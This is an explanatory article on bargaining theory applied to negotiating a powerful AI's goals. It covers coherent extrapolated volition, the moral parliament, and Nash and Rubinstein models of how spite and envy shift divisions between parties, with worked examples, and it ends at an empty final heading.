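# Spiteful and envious preferences in negotiations over a shared AI's objectives

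## Negotiating what a shared AI should pursue

Spite and envy are preferences about how other people fare. A spiteful person values another's loss for its own sake, and an envious person dislikes others having more. Economists study how such preferences change the outcome of bargaining, and moral philosophers disagree about whether collective decisions should count them at all. Both questions bear on proposals for a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) to take its goals from a negotiation among many people's values. An agent called a delegate would negotiate for each person's values or each value system.

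No single objective suits everyone affected by an AI that could reshape the world. If the builders give it their own values, everyone else has a reason to stop them or to build a rival system first. If a majority decides every question, a minority may lose on all of them, including the few it cares about most. Negotiation lets each party concede on questions that matter little to it and hold out on those that matter most.

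### What people would want on reflection

People can also be mistaken about what they want, and one early proposal would correct for such mistakes before combining anyone's wishes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew the contents. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what that person would choose after improvements such as knowing more. Yudkowsky asks what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki page by Yudkowsky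 and others, groups the improvements into three kinds: better knowledge of facts and consequences, exposure to more arguments and a better grasp of which are valid, and greater self-knowledge, with some added self-control.

The word "coherent" refers to the next step, which combines the extrapolated wishes of all living people. The AI would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they do not. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want protection from an AI that would turn them into paperclips but still differ over pizza toppings, so the system should provide the protection and leave the toppings alone. Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky supposes that 10% of humanity with a strong, clear preference might offset 60% with a slight and muddled one. He also sets a lower bar for wishes that rule an outcome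 out than for wishes that steer toward a particular one.

None of this is bargaining. The procedure in the 2004 paper is only a starting point, meant to find out which procedure humanity would prefer and then be replaced by it. Yudkowsky is wary even of building compromise into it, because people who later wanted to remove compromise would have to compromise on how to remove it.

Yudkowsky's reason for including everyone also applies to the bargaining proposals. He argues that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial design. His example is a character called Dennis, who believes that he ought to own the world. A bystander advising the programmers might prefer to own it himself. But if the programmers remove every adviser's name from his own advice, the best general principle he can still offer is that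 they should ignore claims like Dennis's. Arbital offers a hopeful analogy for the agreement that might follow. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree to settle the question by experiment, and people with opposed values might likewise accept a common procedure before anyone knows its result.

That agreement may be harder to reach than the analogy suggests. A reader commenting on the Arbital page objects that giving every living person equal weight would sharply reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and so is a poor way to win their cooperation. People could also argue for other weightings, such as by present influence or with an equal share for everyone who has ever lived.

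On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests coherent extrapolated volition as a candidate goal for the second AI, and only if its builders are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal. He argues that the first AI should do something limited, because an open-ended, autonomous mission is harder to make safe than a bounded task, and even phrases such as "know more" are complicated and value-laden.

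### A parliament of delegates

The idea of negotiation comes from work on a different problem, how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that such a person imagine a parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it, the delegates bargain for one another's support, and the person does what the parliament votes for. Suppose someone gives 90% to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the sum of happiness. He would live mostly for himself but might donate part of his income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other matters to secure the donation. Bostrom offers the parliament as a metaphor that seems roughly right.

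Under plain majority voting, delegates with 51% of the seats could pass anything they liked and would have no reason to bargain with the rest. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as though a lottery will settle each vote, with an option's chance of winning equal to its share of the ballots. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates never find this out.

To illustrate the trick with invented numbers, suppose 60 delegates want policy A and 40 want policy B. Each side values its own policy at 1 and the other's at 0, and both value a compromise, C, at 0.8. Under majority rule, the 60 can get 1 for certain, so they have no reason to accept C. If the delegates expect a lottery between A and B weighted by votes, the larger side expects an average of 0.6 and the smaller side 0.4. Both do better with C, so all 100 delegates vote for it, and the count selects it outright.

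Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the rule "proportional chances voting" and defend it because it protects minorities and gives delegates an incentive to find compromises. In their example, a diner named Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare counts, 30% to one that also counts animals such as pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a flat ban on pork. Of the 100 delegates representing these views, the largest bloc wants the pie, but 60 strongly oppose it. Only 10 strongly oppose the clams, and none strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord therefore judge curry the most plausible result, though many delegates would have ranked something else first. They do not claim to derive this result, because the example has too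 little structure.

The lottery rule works only if the delegates hold a false belief. Newberry and Ord can stipulate this belief because their delegates are imaginary, and they grant that the members of a real parliament would eventually realize they were being deceived. Capable software agents negotiating for actual people might realize it too. The parliament can also make inconsistent decisions. With three equal blocs, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Combining all decisions into one negotiation removes this problem, but that negotiation would be too complex for anyone to work through.

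On Arbital, Yudkowsky extends the parliament from one person's doubts to the values of many people. He uses it to explain why a minority need not seize control of the AI to protect what it cares about. If a small group cares intensely about animals, its delegates can concentrate their limited negotiating strength on that issue and prevail, without anyone starting a fight over who rules the world. The argument depends on the factual assumption, which Yudkowsky states, that most of humanity would not get a great deal out of hurting animals.

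### The bargaining problem

A parliamentary model specifies how delegates vote but not what deal they will strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use bargaining theory to determine that deal. Bargaining theory is a branch of economics that grew out of John Nash's work in the early 1950s.

A bargaining problem consists of the feasible outcomes, the value each party places on each of them, and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets, or what the theorist assumes it gets, if they reach no agreement. Lotteries over outcomes are also feasible, so the parties can compromise by randomizing between outcomes as well as by choosing an intermediate one. A party's gain from a deal is the value it places on the deal minus its value at the disagreement point. No party accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than at the disagreement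 point.

Many deals usually pass that test, and the Nash solution picks out the one that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. For two parties who value a deal at u₁ and u₂, and who would have d₁ and d₂ without it, the quantity to maximize is

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

The reason for multiplying, and not adding, lies in four conditions that Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, sets out:

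- No feasible outcome is better for everyone than the chosen one.
- If the situation is symmetric between the parties, they fare equally.
- Changing the units in which one party's values come does not change the deal.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change it either.

Only the product rule satisfies all four conditions. The condition about units matters most when the parties have unlike values. If a delegate multiplies all its numbers by ten, the product grows tenfold for every possible deal and the same deal still has the highest product, so nobody has to decide how one party's satisfaction compares with another's. The last condition is the contested one, because options that nobody chooses may still affect how the parties bargain. Vartiainen also describes a separate route to the Nash solution, in which two equally impatient parties take turns making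 offers and their deal approaches that solution as the wait between offers shrinks. If one party is more patient than the other, it gets a better deal.

To account for blocs of unequal size, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each party's gain to a power equal to its weight before multiplying the gains. In the invented parliament of 60 and 40, with a disagreement point of zero for both, the compromise C also has the highest weighted product.

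In the simplest example, two selfish parties with equal weight divide one unit of a good. Each values exactly the amount it receives, and both get nothing if the talks fail. When the first party takes x, the second takes 1 − x, and the product of their gains is x(1 − x). This product peaks at 0.25 when x = 0.5, so each party gets half. A split of 0.6 and 0.4 gives only 0.24.

If the first party now has an outside option, a payoff of 0.4 that it collects if the talks fail, and the second party would get nothing, the first party's gain shrinks to x − 0.4 and the product becomes (x − 0.4)(1 − x). The product is zero at x = 0.4 and x = 1, and it peaks halfway between them, at x = 0.7. The first party now gets 0.7 and the second 0.3. In effect, the first party sets aside the 0.4 it could have had anyway, and the two split the remaining 0.6 equally. The first party never uses its outside option,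 but having one increases its share by 0.2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the general point that a party with little to gain from agreement has the stronger bargaining position.

The disagreement point therefore strongly affects who gets what, and in a negotiation over an AI's goals it may be partly a matter of choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face this difficulty with moral theories. Theories do not literally bargain, so no fact settles what would happen if they failed to agree. The theorist might assume the worst available result for each party, a fixed default such as doing nothing, or a draw in which one randomly chosen party decides everything alone, which has its own dangers. For one person's moral uncertainty, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining does less well overall than at least one version of the main rival method, which averages the theories' verdicts,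 weighted by each theory's probability.

In both divisions of the unit, each party cares only about its own share, so the second party's 0.3 matters to the first only as an amount it cannot have. Real people often care about more than their own share. The commenter on Arbital observes that many people have preferences about what happens in the world, and not only about their own lives. Some of those preferences may concern how well or badly particular other people do, and they may survive reflection. A party that wants another to lose would count that loss as a gain, so it might see some value in a breakdown that left both with nothing. How does such a wish change a negotiation over a shared AI's goals, and should the negotiation give it any weight?

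## Spite, envy and the attitudes that resemble them

A delegate can bargain over a wish only if it can put a value on it. For wishes about other people, that takes an extra term on top of the simple case in which each party values exactly what it receives. Call two parties Ann and Ben, and write x for Ann's share and y for Ben's. If Ann is selfish, a deal is worth x to her. If she is spiteful, Ben's share counts against the deal:

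u = x − s·y

The number s, which is greater than zero, measures how spiteful Ann is. With s = 0.5, a deal that gives Ann 6 units and Ben 4 is worth 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4 to her. If Ben's share fell to 3 and hers stayed at 6, the deal would be worth 4.5 to her.

The number s also determines how much Ann will give up to hurt Ben. She gives up a unit of her own whenever that makes Ben lose more than 1/s units, which is two units when s = 0.5. As long as s is below 1, Ben has to lose more than she does, but if s is greater than 1, she will accept a larger loss than the one she inflicts. Evolutionary theorists use the word "spite" in much the same way. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) repeats the biologist W. D. Hamilton's definition of spite, a willingness to harm oneself to harm another more, and uses the formula above to measure a "degree of spite" between 0 and 1.

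No value of s describes a person with no self-interest at all. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) covers that case by having a spiteful bidder maximize (1 − w) times her own payoff minus w times her competitors' payoffs. At w = 1/3 she makes the same choices as Ann with s = 0.5, and at w = 1 she wants only to minimize what the others get. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) describes a much milder attitude, in which bidders put their own payoff first and hurt others only when doing so doesn't reduce it. For example, in a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a bidder who is sure to lose can make the winner pay more by raising her bid to just under the winner's.

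In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky coined the term "spoilant" for the extreme case. Spoilants either prefer to invert other agents' utility functions, ranking an outcome higher the worse others find it, or prefer things that happen to minimize those functions. The term excludes anyone who only threatens harm as a negotiating tactic. The first preference is pure spite, but the second need not be spiteful. For example, someone who wants to fill the world with a noise that everyone else finds unbearable may not care how others feel about it, and would be just as content if they came to like it.

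### Envy and the size of the gap

An envious Ann minds only the amount by which Ben is ahead of her. The best-known formula comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, who wanted one simple model for experiments in which people sometimes share and sometimes act selfishly:

u = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The expression max(y − x, 0) is Ben's lead over Ann, or zero if he has none, and α is the strength of her envy. The last term represents her dislike of being ahead, with strength β. At β = 0.5 she does not mind whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to Ben. At β = 1 she would throw a dollar away to shrink her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible, so they keep β below 1. They also assume that β never exceeds α, because people generally suffer more from being behind than from being ahead. They see no reason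 to cap α. Setting β to zero leaves only envy in the formula.

Spite and envy differ when Ben is already poorer than Ann and loses a unit that nobody else receives. Ann then values the situation more if she is spiteful, but not if she is only envious. The table shows the change in the value Ann places on the situation, first when she is ahead and then when she is behind.

| Ann's attitude | Ann has 6, Ben falls from 4 to 3 | Ann has 4, Ben falls from 6 to 5 |
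|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Spiteful (s = 0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Envious (α = 1, β = 0) | 0 | +1 |
| Envious, and averse to being ahead (α = 1, β = 0.25) | −0.25 | +1 |
| Envious, and fond of being ahead (α = 1, β = −0.25) | +0.25 | +1 |

The right-hand column is much less informative because, whatever the numbers, any choice Ann makes from envy while she is behind could also come from spite. When she is behind, her envy gives u = (1 + α)x − α·y. Dividing by 1 + α changes only the units and gives the spite formula with s = α/(1 + α). An envious person with α = 1 makes the same choices as a spiteful person with s = 0.5, as long as she stays behind. Fehr and Schmidt likewise calculate that someone who is behind will give up a dollar if it costs the other person (1 + α)/α dollars, or $1.25 when α = 4. However large α grows, the equivalent s stays below 1, so envy alone never leads anyone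 to give up more than the other person loses.

The literature uses these labels loosely. Fehr and Schmidt's later survey, *Experimental Evidence and New Theories* (2006), describes 23% of the subjects in one experiment as spiteful because they cut the payoff of an opponent who was better off, though envy predicts the same behavior. Beckman, Zheng and colleagues (2002) estimated the two motives separately in an experiment on "envy and malice".

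With more than two parties, the result of the test also depends on whom Ann compares herself with. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, she compares herself with each other person in turn. Their survey describes a rival model by Bolton and Ockenfels in which she looks only at her share of the total and likes an equal share best. Suppose Ann has 4, Ben has 2 and a third person has 12. Ann holds 22% of the total, less than an equal third. If Ben, already the poorest, loses a unit, her share rises to 23.5% and she is better off under the rival model. In a negotiation among many delegates, an envious party of this type could favour losses for people poorer than itself.

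Philosophers define envy as an emotion, which the formula leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* describes an "envious preference", in which a person would rather neither they nor their rival had some good than only the rival had it. Any α above zero produces that preference. A person who badly wants a friend's skill but doesn't want the friend to lose it has an α of zero, and philosophers disagree over whether to call this "benign envy" or not envy at all. The encyclopedia also describes a "decent envier", who wants the rival to lose the good but would not press a button to make that happen, even in secret, because he likes the rival or thinks it would be wrong. His delegate would have to decide whether to report the envy as one of his wants or to report only the choice he would make after weighing everything.

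### Hostility that depends on who the other person is

So far s has been a fixed number that applies to everyone, but most real hostility is more selective. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI systems, call an agent spiteful if it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences" under at least some conditions. They distinguish general spite, which targets other agents as such, from vengefulness, which targets those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm, and from spite toward a particular group. In these cases s is positive for everyone, for wrongdoers, or for members of the group, respectively. They judge that a general wish to impose large costs on others is rare among humans, while a wish to punish wrongdoing is everywhere.

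Economists have modelled this kind of selectivity. In Levine's model, as described in Fehr and Schmidt's survey, the weight Ann puts on Ben's share depends on both her kindness and his. Suppose Ann is mildly kind, at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Ben's kindness counts half as much as hers. If Ben is kind, at 0.5, she puts a weight of (0.2 + 0.25)/1.5 = 0.3 on his share and wants him to do well. If he is spiteful, at −0.7, the weight is (0.2 − 0.35)/1.5 = −0.1, and she behaves like a spiteful person with s = 0.1. In Rotemberg's model, described in the same survey, the weight drops abruptly to −1, which means s = 1, when the person receiving an offer judges that the proposer's goodwill is below some minimum.

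Retribution, the view that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer, is a form of vengeful spite on Macé and colleagues' definition, because the retributivist values the harm for its own sake. Punishing someone to deter others does not count, because the harm is then only a means. But retribution usually has a limit that general spite lacks. If Ben has 10 units and Ann thinks he should lose 3 for his theft, she gains from each unit he loses until he reaches 7, and she may consider any further loss unjust. A psychological review that Macé and colleagues quote supports this, finding that people who set a punishment focus more on whether it matches the offence than on whether it will prevent another.

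Someone who hates a group can hate Ben just for belonging to it, whatever he has done. Even the person who feels this hatred can mistake it for principle. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of goodness. If the campaigner could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and might change his mind. A delegate who worked from his stated views would miss this bitterness, while one who worked from his extrapolated volition might find that he no longer wanted the ban.

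### Rivalry, status and envy-free division

Rivals over a scarce good also gain from each other's losses, but only because the lost units come to them. If Ben's unit is destroyed instead of passing to Ann, a selfish Ann has no reason to be pleased, unless his weakness will help her in a later contest. People also see rivalry where little exists. Macé and colleagues cite research showing that negotiators often commit a "fixed-pie error", overestimating how much one side's gain requires the other's loss. Better information should correct this factual mistake, but spite could persist even with perfect information.

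Status-seeking is harder to separate from spite. A status-seeker likes being ahead, which means a negative β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but leave them out of the model because they have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments it covers. If Ann values each unit of lead as much as she minds each unit of lag, her formula becomes u = x + k(x − y), where k measures how much she cares about the gap between them. Her choices are then identical to those of a spiteful person with s = k/(1 + k). But as a status-seeker, she would stop caring about Ben's payoff if she no longer compared herself with him, and she would gain nothing from a loss that left their relative standing unchanged. If she were spiteful, she would gain from Ben's loss in both cases.

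Envy-freeness is a property of a division, not a motive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a division is "envy-free" when nobody prefers anyone else's bundle of goods to their own. Suppose Ann values a forest at 6 and a lake at 4, while Ben values the lake at 10 and the forest at 2. If Ann gets the forest and Ben the lake, neither would swap, so the division is envy-free. If Ann gets the lake and Ben the forest, both would swap, so the division is not envy-free, even if each cares only about their own share and so feels no envy. An envious Ann might still mind the first division, because Ben gets 10 from it and she gets only 6.

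### Another's resources or another's satisfaction

That last complaint concerns Ben's satisfaction rather than his property. Ray and Vohra (2020) point out in *Games of Love and Hate* that people may envy others' economic position or care about the payoffs others derive from it. If Ben inherits a mansion he does not want, Ann will mind if she dislikes his having more resources, but not if she only dislikes his being more satisfied. Fehr and Schmidt's model is based on money. Macé and colleagues' definition of spite and Yudkowsky's definition of spoilants refer to preferences and utility functions, which measure satisfaction.

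In a negotiation over an AI's goals, spite aimed at a person's satisfaction can extend to anything that person cares about. If Ben cares about a distant wilderness that he will never own or visit, Ann has a reason to want it ruined only if her spite is aimed at his satisfaction. This kind of spite also requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, a problem the Nash solution avoids. Multiplying all of Ben's satisfaction values by ten would make Ann's spite ten times as strong unless her s were divided by ten.

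When both parties are spiteful about satisfaction, their utilities depend on each other. Let a be the value Ann gets from her own share before any feelings about Ben, and b the corresponding value for Ben. If each subtracts s times the other's utility, then

U_A = a − s·U_B and U_B = b − s·U_A.

Putting the second equation into the first gives U_A = a − s·b + s²·U_A, and so

U_A = (a − s·b)/(1 − s²).

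This is a special case of a formula in *Affective interdependence and welfare* by Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023). With a = 6, b = 4 and s = 0.5, Ann's utility is 4/0.75, or about 5.33, and Ben's is about 1.33. Spite about resources gave Ann 4 for the same division. The two results differ only in units, by the constant factor 1/(1 − s²). The Nash solution does not depend on units, so the simple formula x − s·y leads to the same deals whenever s is below 1 and each party gets one unit of value from each unit of its share.

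At s = 1 the formula divides by zero. The two equations then require U_A + U_B to equal both a and b, so there is no solution if a and b differ and infinitely many if they are equal. Above 1 there is a solution again, but it is absurd. With s = 2, an extra unit for Ann lowers her calculated utility by a third of a unit. Ray and Vohra quote the economist David Pearce on the equivalent problem with mutual affection, in which the effects spiral and never settle. In the spiteful version, a one-unit loss to Ann raises Ben's utility by 2, which lowers hers by a further 4, and so on. The threshold also matters for spite about resources, although the arithmetic still works there. If both parties have an s above 1, each gains when both lose a unit.

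The two parties need not be equally spiteful. Heifetz and colleagues require only that the product of the two weights be less than 1, so one party can have an s of 2 if the other's is below 0.5. If one is spiteful and the other kind, the product is negative and the condition always holds. For larger groups of benevolent people, *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. In the simplest case that satisfies its conditions, the weights each person places on the others add up to less than 1.

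Where the equations do behave well, Ray and Vohra prove a theorem about people whose utility depends only on their own actions and on other people's utilities. At any equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their own action alone, no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. This holds for hatred as well as for love, so people who hate each other but control only their own affairs would have nothing to gain from negotiating. Heifetz and colleagues trace the exceptions to cases where one person's action directly affects another or where everyone draws on a common stock, such as a cake. Both conditions apply to parties who share one AI.

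### Three hard cases

Suppose a torture victim wants her torturer punished, then learns that he can never hurt anyone again and that punishing him would deter nobody. If she loses interest, she wanted his suffering only as a means to safety. If she still wants him to suffer, her wish is retributive, and Macé and colleagues would class it as vengeful spite. It is still very different from general spite, because it applies to one man, would vanish if she found that she had accused the wrong person, and probably stops at some amount of punishment. It is less clear whether her wish would survive extrapolation. Arbital gives the example of someone determined to take revenge on the Capulets, who gives up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. That argument concerns consequences, and a victim who had never been thinking about consequences could accept all of it and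 still want the punishment.

A believer can think that heretics deserve hell and still hope that they repent or receive mercy, in which case his s is zero. If he wants them sent to hell but would be pleased if a heretic repented, he is a retributivist who cares about guilt. If repentance would disappoint him, he is hostile to the group and uses desert as an excuse. Macé and colleagues treat eternal torment as an extreme form of retribution. Because the torment is eternal, no amount of suffering would be enough, so it lacks the limit that usually separates retribution from general spite. The believer's wish for this punishment also rests on beliefs about God and sin. If those beliefs are false, extrapolation would correct them, and a delegate for his extrapolated volition might never ask for hell.

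A worker who rejects a raise because a colleague got more may be envious or spiteful. Suppose both earn 10, the employer offers her 11 and her colleague 14, and her refusal would cancel both raises. An envious worker values accepting at 11 − 3α and refusing at 10, so she refuses when α is above 1/3. A spiteful worker values accepting at 11 − 14s and refusing at 10 − 10s, so she refuses when s is above 1/4. Her refusal alone does not show which she is, so one would have to ask whether she would still want her colleague's raise cancelled if she were the one getting 14.

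If her colleague gets 14 whatever she does, refusing leaves her a unit poorer and further behind, so neither envy nor spite can explain her refusal. She might be protesting against a decision she sees as unfair. Her feeling would then be resentment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates from envy because it includes a moral complaint. The two are hard to tell apart in pay surveys. Fehr and Schmidt cite a study of about 10,000 people in Britain which found that, other things equal, people were markedly less satisfied with their jobs when comparable workers earned more. Either feeling could produce that result.

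## How spite and envy change the division when the fallback is fixed

Ann and Ben have one unit to divide, and both get nothing if the talks fail. If both are selfish, the Nash solution gives each of them half. Now suppose that Ben is spiteful and Ann is still selfish. When Ann takes x, Ben takes 1 − x but subtracts s·x because of what she has, so he values the deal at

(1 − x) − s·x = 1 − (1 + s)x.

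He values a breakdown at zero, since neither of them then has anything. The product of their gains is x(1 − (1 + s)x). This is zero when Ann gets nothing and again when she gets 1/(1 + s), the most that Ben would accept, and it peaks halfway between the two:

x = 1/(2(1 + s)).

At s = 0.5 Ann's share falls from a half to a third, and at s = 1 it falls to a quarter.

Ben gains because he loses less from a breakdown when Ann loses too. At an equal split with s = 0.5, a breakdown would take 0.5 from each of them, but it would also spare Ben the displeasure of seeing Ann with 0.5, which he counts as 0.25. He also wants a larger share more than she does, because whatever he wins comes out of hers. If each could hold out for another 0.1 at some risk of a breakdown, Ann would accept a risk of up to about 17%, and Ben would accept up to 37.5%. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models this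 kind of trade-off. Each player chooses how tough to be, toughness raises the chance of a breakdown, and the more risk-averse player ends up with less. A spiteful player has less to fear from a breakdown, so he can be tougher.

By Ben's own valuation, the extra share Ann gives him only offsets his dislike of her having any. At s = 0.5 he gets 2/3 and subtracts 1/6 for Ann's third, which leaves 0.5, the same value a selfish person would get from an equal split. He ends up with 0.5 at every value of s.

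The transfer to a spiteful party grows with the number of people he is spiteful toward. Suppose ten parties must all agree, and only Ben is spiteful, with s = 0.5 toward each of the others. If he were selfish, everyone would get 0.1. With his spite, the Nash solution gives Ben 0.4, four times as much, and gives the other nine about 0.067 each, a third less. Ben needs 0.3 to offset the 0.6 that the others hold in total, and he gets 0.1 beyond that.

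### Envy and outside options

Envy does not change the simple division, and the parties settle on half each however large α is. An envious Ben minds only when Ann gets more than he does. If she gets at most half, he values the deal at 1 − x, as a selfish person would, so the product of gains rises until x reaches 0.5. Past that point the product falls even when Ben is selfish, and his envy makes it fall faster.

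Envy starts to matter when Ann has an advantage to begin with. Give her the outside option of 0.4 that raised her share to 0.7 against a selfish Ben, and let Ben's envy be α = 1. For any x above 0.5 he values the deal at

(1 − x) − (2x − 1) = 2 − 3x.

Ben is also envious if the talks fail, because Ann then gets 0.4 and he gets nothing. He values that outcome at −0.4, so his gain from a deal is 2.4 − 3x. The product of their gains, (x − 0.4)(2.4 − 3x), is zero at x = 0.4 and x = 0.8 and peaks midway, at x = 0.6, so Ben's envy lowers Ann's share by 0.1.

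That answer depends on counting Ben's envy at the disagreement point too. Setting his fallback value to zero, because he receives nothing, would give Ann a share of only 0.53. That would be an error, because it leaves out the envy Ben would feel if negotiations broke down and left him well behind her.

Spite of s = 0.5 also brings Ann down to 0.6 here, because it leads to the same choices as envy of α = 1 when Ben is behind. With spite, Ann keeps the value of her outside option and the parties divide the rest as before, so she gets 0.4 plus a third of the remaining 0.6. Her outside option partly protects her because Ben cannot take it away by refusing a deal.

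Strong spite can reduce Ann's share further than strong envy can. However large Ben's envy α becomes, her share never falls below 0.55, because even an extremely envious Ben dislikes a breakdown that leaves her with 0.4 and him with nothing. With spite, her share is 0.5 at s = 2 and approaches 0.4 as s rises further, so that she gains almost nothing over a breakdown.

### When everyone is spiteful

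If there is no outside option and Ann is as spiteful as Ben, she rejects any deal in which her share is less than s times his. She therefore needs at least s/(1 + s), and so does Ben. At s = 0.5 that minimum is a third, so a deal is acceptable to both only if it gives Ann between a third and two thirds. The Nash solution is the middle of that range, an equal split, which is also the solution when both are selfish.

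| Spite, s | Ann's share if only Ben is spiteful | Range of Ann's share acceptable to both if both are spiteful | Each party's gain from the equal split if both are spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 only | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | none | none |

Mutual spite is easy to miss in such a negotiation because the parties reach the same even division that two selfish people would, but they gain less from it. At s = 0.8 each party gains a fifth of what a selfish person would, so a little time or effort spent negotiating, or a small misjudgment of what the other will accept, could be enough to prevent a deal. Beyond s = 1, no division is better for both than nothing. Both parties then prefer breakdown to the even division, and a more skilled mediator could not help.

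If the parties are not equally spiteful, a range of divisions remains acceptable to both as long as the product of their two values of s is below 1. Heifetz and colleagues found the same limit for people whose satisfactions depend on each other. A party with s = 2 needs two thirds of the unit. It can still reach a deal with a party whose s is 0.4, because the second party would let the first have up to about 0.71.

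The limit is much lower in larger groups. When one of n parties receives a unit, the recipient gains 1 and each of the n − 1 others loses s. If s is greater than 1/(n − 1), those losses add up to more than the gain, so every possible division leaves at least one party worse off than if no one received anything. With 11 parties the limit is 0.1, and with a million it is about one in a million. This calculation assumes that spite adds up, so a person who minds one stranger's gain minds a thousand strangers' gains a thousand times as much. Someone whose total hostility is limited would not block agreement in this way. The calculation also assumes that each party's share benefits only that party. If the AI could produce things that benefit everyone at once, there would be more to gain from agreeing, though a spiteful party would still mind other people's enjoyment of those things.

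### Taking turns to make offers

The Nash solution specifies a deal without describing any offers or refusals. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the bargaining itself. One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds. A share received one round later is worth only δ times as much, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Both parties know all of this.

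If Ann proposes first and both are selfish, she has to offer Ben just enough to stop him waiting. By refusing, he would become the proposer in the next round and get the proposer's share, x, which is worth δ·x to him now. So Ann offers him δ·x and keeps the rest, which means x = 1 − δ·x and therefore

x = 1/(1 + δ).

At δ = 0.9, Ann gets 0.526 and Ben gets 0.474. Ben accepts at once. Ann gets slightly more because she moves first, and her share approaches a half as the parties become more patient.

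Guha (2016), in *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game*, adds a player who enjoys the other's deprivation. This malicious player collects a payoff of κ in every round in which the other gets no part of the unit, whether or not she gets anything herself. Suppose Ben is malicious and Ann, who is not, proposes first. When Ben refuses, he gets κ immediately and makes the next proposal, in which he will keep some share y. Ann must therefore offer him κ + δ·y. When Ben proposes, he has to leave Ann only δ·x, so y = 1 − δ·x. Combining the two conditions gives

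x = (1 − δ − κ)/(1 − δ²).

At δ = 0.9 and κ = 0.05, Ann's share is 0.05/0.19, or 0.263, half of what she would get if Ben were selfish. Ben gets the larger share whenever κ is above 0.005. As κ approaches 0.1, Ann's share approaches zero.

These small payoffs have such large effects because they add up over the rounds. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 0.05 in every round forever is worth 0.5 today, so Ben can refuse every offer and still have the equivalent of half the unit. More patience increases the effect of κ because the future rounds in which Ann goes without then count for more.

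Guha's malice differs slightly from the spite in the earlier formula. In the basic version, Ben's pleasure ends once Ann gets any share, so he doesn't care whether she ends up with 0.1 or 0.4 except through its effect on his own share. Guha also tries a version in which Ben's satisfaction depends continuously on the final division, and Ann's share becomes 0.276. If we instead put the ordinary spite formula into Rubinstein's model, with each round of delay worth nothing to either party, the same reasoning gives Ann 1/((1 + s)(1 + δ)), which is 0.351 when s = 0.5 and 0.263 when s = 1. A malice payoff of 0.05 per round therefore has the same effect as strong spite (s = 1), where Ben would give up a unit to take one from Ann. As δ approaches 1, Ann's share approaches 1/(2(1 + s)), the figure from the Nash solution, so the result is the same under both theories of bargaining.

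When both players are malicious, the proposer can do better or worse than in Rubinstein's model. Two equally malicious players with κ = 0.04 divide the unit almost evenly, with 0.505 for the proposer. If the respondent's κ is 0.06 and the proposer's is 0.02, the proposer gets only 0.305. These deals exist only while the two players' κ values add up to less than 1 − δ (0.1 here). For equally malicious players the limit is 0.05 each, which matches s = 1, so the alternating-offers model breaks down at the same point where the range of agreement closes in the Nash calculation. Guha (2019), in *Malice and patience in Rubinstein bargaining*, examines players beyond that kind of limit and finds that highly malicious, highly patient players choose to disagree forever. They still refuse to agree when they know of a deadline after which outsiders take the unit or it disappears.

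### Envy and mixed attitudes in the same model

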